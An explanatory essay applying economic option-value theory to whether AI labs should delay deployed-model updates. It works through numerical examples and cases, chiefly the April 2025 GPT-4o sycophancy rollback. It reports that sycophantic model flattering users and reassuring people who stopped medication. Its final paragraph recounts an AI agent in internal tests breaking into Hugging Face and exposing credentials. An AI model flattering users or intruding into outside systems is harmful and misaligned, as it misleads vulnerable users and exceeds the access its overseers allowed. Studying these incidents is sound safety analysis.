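# The option value of not updating a deployed AI system

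## What a lab decides when it updates a deployed model

A company that runs a public AI system updates it often. When a new version is ready, the company can release it immediately, or keep the current one and decide later, when it knows more. Waiting delays the improvement for users if the new version is better, but spares them the harm if it is worse. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

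A *lab* is a company that develops AI systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. An *update* is any change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour, from one new sentence of instructions to a replacement model. The *current version* is the model already in use, which stays in use if the lab waits. For each update, the lab must decide whether the evidence it would gain by waiting is worth more than the benefit it would postpone.

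### What can change in a deployed system

A system like ChatGPT is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a lab sets through training and that computers use to turn a user's text into a reply. The lab adds written instructions, settings, filters, and software that carries messages to and from the model. Staff can change any of these parts without changing the others.

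The quickest part to change is usually the *system prompt*, text that the product places at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's supplies up-to-date information, such as which models the company currently offers, and encourages certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model directly, so the same model can behave differently in the product and through the API. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company used a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, more conversational.

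Settings are nearly as easy to change. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and a setting controls how much they reason. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, because some users were waiting so long that the screen appeared frozen. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

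*Post-training* is a deeper change because it alters the model's weights. A lab first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this further training. First, staff fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt several times, the lab scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much the lab counts each signal shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in this way for five major updates in the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each update, staff tested many small adjustments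 separately and then combined them into a single candidate.

Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a lab runs alongside the model. Some block dangerous requests, and others route requests to different models. In 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. That October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations and changed the router to send them to it, updating a model and a safeguard at the same time.

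A lab can also update the serving software, which runs the model and manages what it receives. Engineers usually do this to save time or money, but it can unintentionally change the model's behaviour. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Seven months earlier, three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

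The largest update replaces the whole model, which can change abilities, tone and speed together. GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users in 2025. The lab tends to withdraw the older model eventually. In May 2026 OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Labs also often make other changes when they release a new model. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 with a revised system prompt on its website. On the same day it added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt, so a difference that someone noticed that week could have had any of several causes.

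That added instruction suggests that the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. It set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no *regressions*, meaning tasks that the current version handles and the update does not. Staff later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

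Updates also differ in how easily a lab can reverse them. Engineers can undo a change to a prompt or setting by restoring the old text or value. Undoing a change of model takes longer because they have to move traffic back to the earlier one. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it patched the system prompt overnight but needed about 24 hours to return all users to the earlier version (a full *rollback*). If a lab publishes a model's weights for others to run on their own machines, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025, it cannot recall the copies.

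The time users spend with a faulty update differs from the time engineers need to undo it, as the dates Anthropic and OpenAI have published for five cases show.

| Update | Kind | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort lowered | Setting | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time lowered by accident | Setting | February 4, 2026 | 25 days |
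| Claude Code's clearing of old reasoning | Serving software | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length instruction | System prompt | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| New snapshot of OpenAI's o4-mini | Model | June 6, 2025 | Under a week |

The two settings were among the easiest things on the list to change back, but they stayed wrong the longest. Anthropic spent weeks trying to make the first setting more visible before it gave up on the new default. In the case of the cleared reasoning, the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these, noticing the fault and agreeing on a response took far longer than repairing it.

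### From candidate to full release

OpenAI has described how it reviews a new version of a ChatGPT model. Suppose the candidate is a model retrained to give shorter answers.

The review begins with *offline evaluation*, in which staff run the candidate on stored sets of questions and score the results, without involving users. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and it uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. In this case, the scores might show that the shorter answers contain more arithmetic mistakes. The tests are repeatable, but they cover only what someone thought to include.

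Experts then spend time talking to the candidate model, in sessions that OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written principles for model behaviour, and they look for anything the scores don't capture, such as correct answers that are curt with a worried user. Their findings are judgements, which are hard to weigh against good scores. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to letting such judgements block a launch even when the scores are good.

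Safety evaluation checks whether the candidate meets a minimum standard. In 2025 the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects like suicide and health, but it used its measures of deception and hallucination (confident invention) mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat those as grounds for blocking too. A model that may be more capable than any before it gets further checks, such as whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave (red teaming). Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI deploys such a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, adding safeguards if needed to reduce it. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, it sometimes assumed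 that the model had.

If the candidate passes, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the candidate while the rest keep the current version. Staff compare the two groups using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This test is much better suited to showing whether people like the shorter answers than whether the answers are good for them. For some updates, OpenAI has also planned an "alpha" phase before launch for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

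The lab then rolls out the update, sometimes to everyone within days and sometimes by account type. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went to eligible paid plans in July 2026 but not to free users. Monitoring continues after rollout. Automated monitoring caught the problem with the o4-mini snapshot in the table by detecting a rise in flagged content.

OpenAI now has a longer release process for its largest models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, so employees use a model in their own work before the public gets it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

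Labs have often given smaller updates a lighter review, but OpenAI concluded in 2025 that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug that wrongly cleared old reasoning. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it has also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

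Before the A/B test, a lab can gather evidence about an update while the public stays on the current version. From the A/B test onward, the lab learns from people who already have the candidate, and some facts about an update may be available only that way. OpenAI relies on real-world use to spot subtle changes of tone. It also believes that monitoring after deployment addresses many risks of harmful manipulation better than any evaluation beforehand. A longer delay does little to resolve such doubts unless the lab gives some users the candidate.

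### What "not updating" can mean

When a lab has a candidate and does not give it to everyone, it may be doing any of four things.

A lab may *wait and test*, keeping the candidate model internal and the current version in use while staff collect evidence so they can decide soon. OpenAI did roughly this in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra, after seeing early signs that it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations, and concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards for release.

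A lab may *release to a few*, giving the update to a small group while everyone else keeps the current model. If staff study that group before letting more people in, the restricted release gives the lab evidence about the update. If paying customers simply get the new model first, it may be no more than a sales policy. Release notes seldom give enough detail to tell which is happening.

A lab may also *skip this update for the next*, which means never releasing the candidate and keeping the current version until a successor is ready. Much of the work can be kept if the lab builds each update from many small adjustments, because it can carry the good ones forward. Skipped updates are hard to detect from outside. For example, OpenAI's release notes list GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Instant, and readers cannot know whether OpenAI built one.

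Finally, a lab may *keep the current version indefinitely*, without setting a date or test result that would lead it to reconsider. It can do this for some customers and not others. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged for the time being, so developers could still use the model.

These choices differ in what the lab will know later. A lab that waits without testing anything has in practice chosen to keep the current version.

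Deciding whether to update a deployed model is separate from deciding whether to pause training or research. A lab can hold back an update while training the successor at full speed, and it can stop training without users noticing. OpenAI did the latter twice in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. From September 20 to October 1, according to 日本時事新聞, the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Such pauses can delay later updates because candidates arrive later. But a lab that also stops evaluation stops collecting much of the evidence that would make it worth holding back a finished candidate.

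Rules can restrict either training or deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring labs to have structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed period of testing before a lab's own staff may use a new model. It notes that the wait could instead block public release or the training of later versions, but argues against blocking training, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

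Waiting to release a finished update has option value only if tests or time can reduce the lab's uncertainty about the update, the lab cannot fully undo the release, and the lab is free to postpone it.

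## Option value: what it is worth to decide later

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished an update but has not shipped it. The update will be worth 100 more than keeping the current version if it is sound, but will do 500 worth of harm if it hides a fault. Staff estimate a one in ten chance of a fault. The units could be thousands of dollars or any measure that puts benefit and harm on the same scale.

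Shipping today has an expected value of 40. The 0.9 chance of gaining 100 contributes 90, and the 0.1 chance of losing 500 takes away 50. If the lab had to choose today between shipping the update and dropping it for good, it should ship.

The lab can also hold the update for a month while staff run more tests, and in this example the tests are certain to find the fault if there is one. Waiting has a *cost of delay*, the part of an update's benefit that the lab loses by shipping it later. Here it is 10 of the 100, because users go a month without the improvement. If the tests find nothing, the lab ships the update and gains 90. If they find the fault, the lab drops the update and gains nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 90 = 81.

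The option value is the difference, 81 − 40 = 41. In general, it is how much more the best plan is worth if the lab can wait than if it must choose between updating now and never updating. It is also the most the lab should pay to keep the choice open. For example, if a customer's contract required the update today, the lab should accept a penalty of up to 41 to postpone it.

Waiting would still be better than shipping today if the month's delay reduced the 100 by as much as 55. If each extra month reduced it by another 10, the lab could wait up to five months for the same answer and still do better than by shipping today. If the chance of a fault were below about 2%, the lab should ship at once, because the tests would find a fault too rarely to justify the delay.

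The result also depends on whose losses the lab counts. Suppose users and other outsiders bear 400 of the 500 loss, and the lab considers only the 100 it would lose itself. Shipping today then looks worth 80 to the lab and waiting still looks worth 81, so the option value shrinks from 41 to 1. If the delay were slightly longer, the lab would ship today.

The example does not account for the faults that real tests miss, a lab's ability to undo some of the harm by returning users to the earlier version, or what rivals may gain while the lab waits.

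### From forests to factories

Economists first worked out this reasoning for land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs often justifies some restriction on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages choose the irreversible option too often.

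Henry's result holds even for planners who are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. The lab in the example is also risk-neutral, and it waits because it expects to do better on average. A delay can therefore have option value even for a lab with no unusual fear of disaster.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the original model. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods, and development is irreversible. At the start, the planner knows the benefits of development for the first period but not for the second. The question is whether the first-period decision changes if the planner will learn the second-period benefits before that period begins.

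It does, and the proof is short. For a planner who develops everything now, the new facts arrive too late to use, so developing now is worth the same with or without them. For a planner who leaves the land alone, the facts can only help. Someone who first learns the truth and then picks the better course does at least as well, on average, as someone who must pick one course for every case:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

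A and B are the uncertain values of the two courses of action, and E means the average over all possibilities. In the lab's case, A is the value of shipping after a month and B is the value of dropping the update. The left side is 81, because the lab ships only a sound update. The right side is 31, the value of shipping after a month without learning anything. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of holding back but does not change the value of committing.

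Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a perennial wild relative of corn, found by a deliberate search in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the plant's habitat at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion, yet still calculated an option value of $328 million. The planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who overlooked future research would develop if they exceeded them by any amount.

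The model assumes, as Fisher and Hanemann stress, that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone develops the land. Botanists find out what the corn is worth by studying it, not by clearing the hillside. The assumption also holds for a lab when it learns *by waiting*, from testing or the passage of time. It doesn't hold when the lab must learn *by doing*, from evidence that arrives only because people use the system, which is how OpenAI learns about subtle changes of tone.

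In the 1980s economists applied the same reasoning to companies. A company can rarely recover what it spends on a specialised factory, but it can usually choose when to build. Economists call this freedom a *real option*, by analogy with a stock option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates option value with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the widgets are worth $1,100 on average, so building today yields $300. A company that waits a year, and then builds only if the price has risen, can expect $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost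 less than $642, though, the company should build at once, because waiting would lose more in sales than it gained by avoiding a bad investment.

Pindyck also counts the lost option as a cost. Building today uses up an option worth $386, so the factory's full cost is $1,186, which is more than the widgets are worth. The same accounting works for the update. Shipping today brings an expected benefit of 90, but it also causes 50 in expected harm and uses up an opportunity worth 81. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this way of thinking to a much wider audience and is the source of the comparison between "now or later" and "now or never".

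### Why only bad news counts

Only the chance of learning bad news about an update can make waiting worthwhile. Ben Bernanke established this principle in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a 1980 working paper that was published as an article in 1983. According to the paper, an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

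In the lab's case, waiting a month loses 10 if the update is sound and nothing if it is faulty, an average loss of 9. Updating now carries a 0.1 chance of losing 500, an average loss of 50. The lab should therefore wait, and the difference of 41 is again the option value.

The benefit of a sound update doesn't appear in that comparison. Suppose a sound update were worth 1,000 instead of 100 and a month's delay still cost 10. Shipping today would be worth 850 and waiting 891, so the option value would still be 41. Raising the harm from 500 to 600, however, would raise the option value to 51. Learning that the update is sound doesn't add to the value of waiting, because the lab would have shipped it anyway.

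A large benefit can still be a reason to hurry, because users usually lose more when a better update is delayed. If a month's delay lost a tenth of the 1,000, waiting would be worth only 810, and the lab should ship today. Anyone arguing for shipping early therefore has to show that users lose a lot with each month of delay, not just that the update is very good. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* disputes the usual economic interpretation of the principle, but finds that changes confined to sufficiently high profits may not change the point at which firms invest.

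Bernanke wanted to explain why investment sometimes collapses across a whole economy. In one of his examples, foreign energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows whether it will last, so companies can't tell whether to buy machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it. Investment can dry up while they wait to find out, even though buying machines looks better in every period than holding on to their resources. Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no such effect if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that there is nothing to gain from delay when people have no way to learn more. Uncertainty about an update is therefore a reason to hold it back only if waiting is likely to reduce that uncertainty.

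How much an investor can expect to learn depends partly on how much they have already seen. Bernanke pictures past experience as an urn, to which the investor adds a white marble after each good outcome and a black one after each bad outcome. The more marbles the urn holds, the less one more changes the proportions. Investors with little experience should therefore commit less than experienced investors with the same current estimate. By the same reasoning, a lab has more to gain from waiting when it has rarely shipped that kind of update than when the update is routine, provided the new evidence bears on what the lab is unsure about.

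### Quasi-option value and the value of information

The option value of 41 combines a gain from learning with a loss from delay. If the lab waited a month, learned nothing and shipped anyway, its expected value would be 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31. With the tests, waiting is worth 81, so learning adds 50.

Economists call that 50 the *quasi-option value*, which is the value of what the lab learns during a delay, given that it does not take the irreversible step now. Shipping blindly in a month is worth 31, which is 9 less than the 40 from shipping today. Waiting and learning is therefore worth 50 − 9 = 41 more than shipping today.

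Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general formula. When an update is worth shipping today but worth even more if the lab waits, the option value equals the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value" minus the net present value of shipping now. In the example, this is 50 + 31 − 40 = 41. The simple option value, Traeger's term for the 31, is what the lab would gain from being able to ship later if no new evidence arrived. Traeger also shows that his formula agrees with an earlier one by Mensink and Requate, who first subtract the 40 from the 31 and call the result, here −9, the "pure postponement value".

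The two option values can lead to different conclusions, so it matters which one someone is quoting. The table shows the worked example with one number changed at a time.

| | Worked example | Chance of a fault only 1% | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 40 | 94 | −10 |
| Ship after a month without new evidence | 31 | 84.1 | −19 |
| Decide after a month with the evidence | 81 | 89.1 | 81 |
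| Quasi-option value | 50 | 5 | 81 |
| Option value | 41 | 0 | 81 |

When the chance of a fault is 1%, the quasi-option value is still positive, because the test results would be useful to a lab that waited. But the lab would lose more from the delay than it gained from the tests, so it should ship now, and the option value is zero. A lab should therefore wait if the option value is positive, not merely if the quasi-option value is.

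When the harm is 1,000, shipping now has an expected value of −10. Waiting is worth 91 more than shipping, but Traeger puts the option value at only 81, because the lab could avoid the loss of 10 by dropping the update today.

The *value of information* is the most a decision-maker should pay for evidence before choosing. It applies to any decision, including one that nobody needs to postpone. If the lab could run its tests overnight, without delaying the update, the results would be worth 50, because the lab would avoid the expected harm and still gain the full 100 if the update is sound. If the same results take a month, they are worth 41.

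Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a *conditional* value of information, because it assumes that the decision-maker has already ruled out committing now. It is therefore at least as large as the ordinary value of information, and often larger. In the 1% case, the month-long tests have a quasi-option value of 5 but are worth nothing to the lab, because its best course is to ship today without them.

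Evidence is also worth nothing if no result would change the choice. Suppose the lab had ruled out the fault and its staff wanted another month to learn whether the update was worth 100 or 60. The lab would ship in either case, so the answer has no value for this decision.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) warns that some results about option value change when the planner can develop part of the land. A lab that can give an update to some users and not others is in that position. Environmental economists also use "option value" in a different sense, for a premium that risk-averse people will pay to keep access to something they may never use, whether or not they expect to learn anything.

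There are few estimates of how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but made much less difference than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found that the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvements. Neither result transfers directly to software, but the Costa Rican one suggests that a lab should check how confident it is in the 100 and the 500 before it works out the value of another month of testing.

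### The rule for values that never settle

For many projects, no test will end the uncertainty, because their value keeps changing. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; final version 1986), McDonald and Siegel worked out when to invest in such projects. They start with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but once it builds, it can't restore the park's ecology, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

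To calculate the margin, they assume that the project's value moves up and down by random percentages around a steady trend, as economists often assume share prices do. The investor can see the value at each moment but can't predict the next change. The opportunity never expires. The best policy is then to wait until the value first reaches a certain multiple of the cost:

value = b/(b − 1) × cost

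Pindyck gives the formula for b:

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

In this formula, r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income that the investor forgoes by not owning the project, as a share of its value. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the value. Pindyck sets r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%. Since r equals δ, the terms containing their difference are zero. The last term is 2 × 0.04 / 0.2² = 2, so b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The multiple is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

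The multiple rises to about 2.8 if volatility is 30%, and falls to about 1.4 if volatility stays at 20% but the payout rate doubles to 8%. Pindyck uses the model to explain the oil industry's behavior in the mid-1980s, when prices fell but became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and spent less on developing them. Greater uncertainty raised the value of holding the right to drill and of waiting to use it.

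The rule of holding out for a large margin fits model updates poorly. An oil company knows what oil is worth today but not what it will be worth next year, and after a year's wait it will be just as unsure about the year after. Pindyck notes that the future value of such a project is "always uncertain". Since waiting won't end the uncertainty, the company waits for the value to climb. A lab worried about a hidden fault is unsure about something that is already true or false. Once tests have shown whether the fault exists, the lab has no reason to hold out for a large margin. In the worked example, it should ship a sound update at the end of the month even if the remaining benefit is small.

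The rule is a poor guide in the example. If the harm is treated as the investment cost, the expected benefit of 90 is 1.8 times the expected harm of 50. With Pindyck's figures the threshold is 2, so the lab should wait, possibly for years. But an update that loses a tenth of its benefit every month has a payout rate of roughly 120% a year, which lowers the threshold to about 1.02, so the lab should ship today. Neither calculation includes the tests that will settle the matter in a month.

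McDonald and Siegel also consider projects whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for example because somebody else introduces a better product. This risk makes waiting less attractive, because the opportunity may disappear while the investor waits. With interest at 2%, a variance (σ²) of 0.02 and no upward or downward trend, their threshold is again twice the cost. Adding a 10% yearly chance of a drop to zero lowers it to 1.33 times the cost. A hidden fault in an update resembles this risk but has the opposite effect on waiting, because the fault is there from the start and the lab waits in order to find it.

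### When a delay is not an option

A lab could use this kind of arithmetic to excuse almost any delay. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that managers apply the language of options to many business decisions it doesn't suit. The holder of a stock option can't change the share's value, can look up its price at any time, and must decide by a fixed date. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". Companies developing a new technology usually "act and see" instead. They reduce their uncertainty by working on the project, and they keep finding other things to try as they work.

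An option limits losses only if its holder is prepared to abandon it, but a project is hard to abandon because a failed experiment can't prove that it will never succeed. Its managers can always argue that it needs another year or a different market. The executives above them may disagree, but without a deadline or an agreed definition of failure, the two sides negotiate about when to quit. Adner and Levinthal conclude that a series of small investments is not an option merely because the company makes them one at a time.

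A lab that holds back an update can have the reverse problem. Outside a worked example, testing can seldom show that an update has no faults, so anyone who wants to keep waiting can ask for another month because something may still turn up. If nobody is running tests that could change the decision, the lab is waiting blindly, and in the example it loses 9 every month.

Staff also seldom leave a candidate unchanged while they test it. If they find a fault, they may retrain the model and start testing again, which is closer to "act and see". The retrained model is a different update, with its own benefits and chance of a fault, so the lab needs to recalculate the value of waiting. If it reuses the old figure each time, it can justify another month of waiting indefinitely.

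A delay is much more like an option if the lab decides in advance when the delay will end and how to respond to each test result. In the worked example, the lab would ship the update after a month if the tests find nothing and drop it if they find the fault.

Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that a company this strict, abandoning every project that misses its original target, will also throw away useful discoveries made along the way. When other scholars treated this as a problem of implementation, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that it was a strategic choice, because making projects easier to abandon means giving up some of what they might have become. A lab loses less if it can carry the sound parts of a dropped candidate into its next update.

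## Irreversibility: what a rollback can and cannot undo

If an update turns out badly, a lab that hosts its own model can return users to the earlier version, often within a day. Economists developed the idea of option value by thinking about forests and factories, where decisions can't be reversed this way. Someone might therefore object that their reasoning hardly applies to a hosted model, and that a lab should release each update and roll back the ones that fail.

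A rollback can restore the old weights, prompt or setting exactly, but it doesn't reverse what happened while people were using the update, such as someone following bad advice. The *residual loss*, r, is the share of a faulty update's harm that remains after a rollback.

In the worked example, a sound update is worth 100 and a fault, which has a one in ten chance, does 500 worth of harm. If the lab can roll back, the fault costs it only 500r. Shipping now is then worth

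0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500r = 90 − 50r

Waiting a month for perfect tests is still worth 81, so the lab should wait only if r is above 0.18.

| Residual loss (r) | Ship now, roll back if faulty | Wait a month | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 16 |
| 1 | 40 | 81 | 41 |

The break-even value of r depends heavily on how likely a fault is. If the chance of a fault is 5%, waiting is worthwhile only when r is above 0.38. If the chance is 30%, an r of 0.05 is enough.

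The value of r depends partly on how quickly the lab acts. Suppose the 500 would build up evenly over 100 days if nobody intervened, and a rollback would stop the buildup immediately. Each day of delay then adds 0.01 to r, and the lab has 18 days to notice the fault and remove it. The faulty settings in Claude Code and ChatGPT described earlier both stayed in use longer than that.

Staff may also miss some faults. If a rollback prevents 95% of the harm but staff notice only 80% of faults, r averages 0.24, and the lab should wait. The rest of r comes from harm that continues after the rollback, which is much harder to measure.

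### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. The new signal probably made this worse, because people sometimes rate agreeable answers higher.

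Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers A/B tested the handful of candidates with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

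The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

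OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though the company was working on one and Anthropic had built one in 2022. Without such a test, managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts disliked it. They launched it because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, it reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

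OpenAI's staff monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday they started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Within the week OpenAI said that launching the update was "the wrong call". It concluded that the testers had noticed something its evaluations and A/B tests could not measure.

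The episode lasted about five days. If harm built up evenly over 100 days, as in the example, r would be about 0.05, and shipping would have been the better choice unless the chance of a fault was above 29%. But that estimate assumes all the harm stopped with the rollback.

### What the rollback did not recover

The rollback returned users to GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. When an update combines many changes, a rollback removes the good ones along with the bad, so a lab may settle for a version it knows has faults.

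Some users will have acted on what the model told them, and Tuesday's rollback would not have restored a friendship that someone ended that weekend. Even brief exposure may matter. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The experiments didn't study the April update, and people who are less willing to apologise may still do so.

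The most serious harms are the hardest to attribute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Their reporting covers a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, and they do not attribute the cases to that update. These losses would count heavily in r for any version that contributed to them, because no later version can reverse them.

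Users' habits also outlast the version that encouraged them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot and about using it for therapy began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. OpenAI released memory and a new voice mode around the same time, so the model may not have been the only cause. But the rise began almost a year before the April 2025 update, so rolling back that update could not have undone it.

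The strength of these attachments became clear in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 Reddit posts complaining about the change in the first week, at least 30.5% of which involved emotional engagement. An industry study had found that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Reddit posters are not typical users, and upset people post more. Even so, a lab that lets such attachments form may later be unable to remove their cause without hurting the people who have come to depend on it.

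There is less evidence that the April update cost OpenAI lasting trust. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts by their attitude to the AI system they mentioned. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, but the rise began long before April 2025, so the update can't explain all of it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also describe a backlash around GPT-5 followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1, which suggests a lab can win back at least some lost goodwill.

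A data leak is perhaps the simplest example of a loss that a rollback can't reverse, though OpenAI's accounts of the April update mention none. In July 2026, during internal tests at OpenAI, an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack and identify the affected credentials. The main model involved was an internal research model, not a public release, but the same problem would arise with a released model because shutting down an agent does not make a stolen password secret again.

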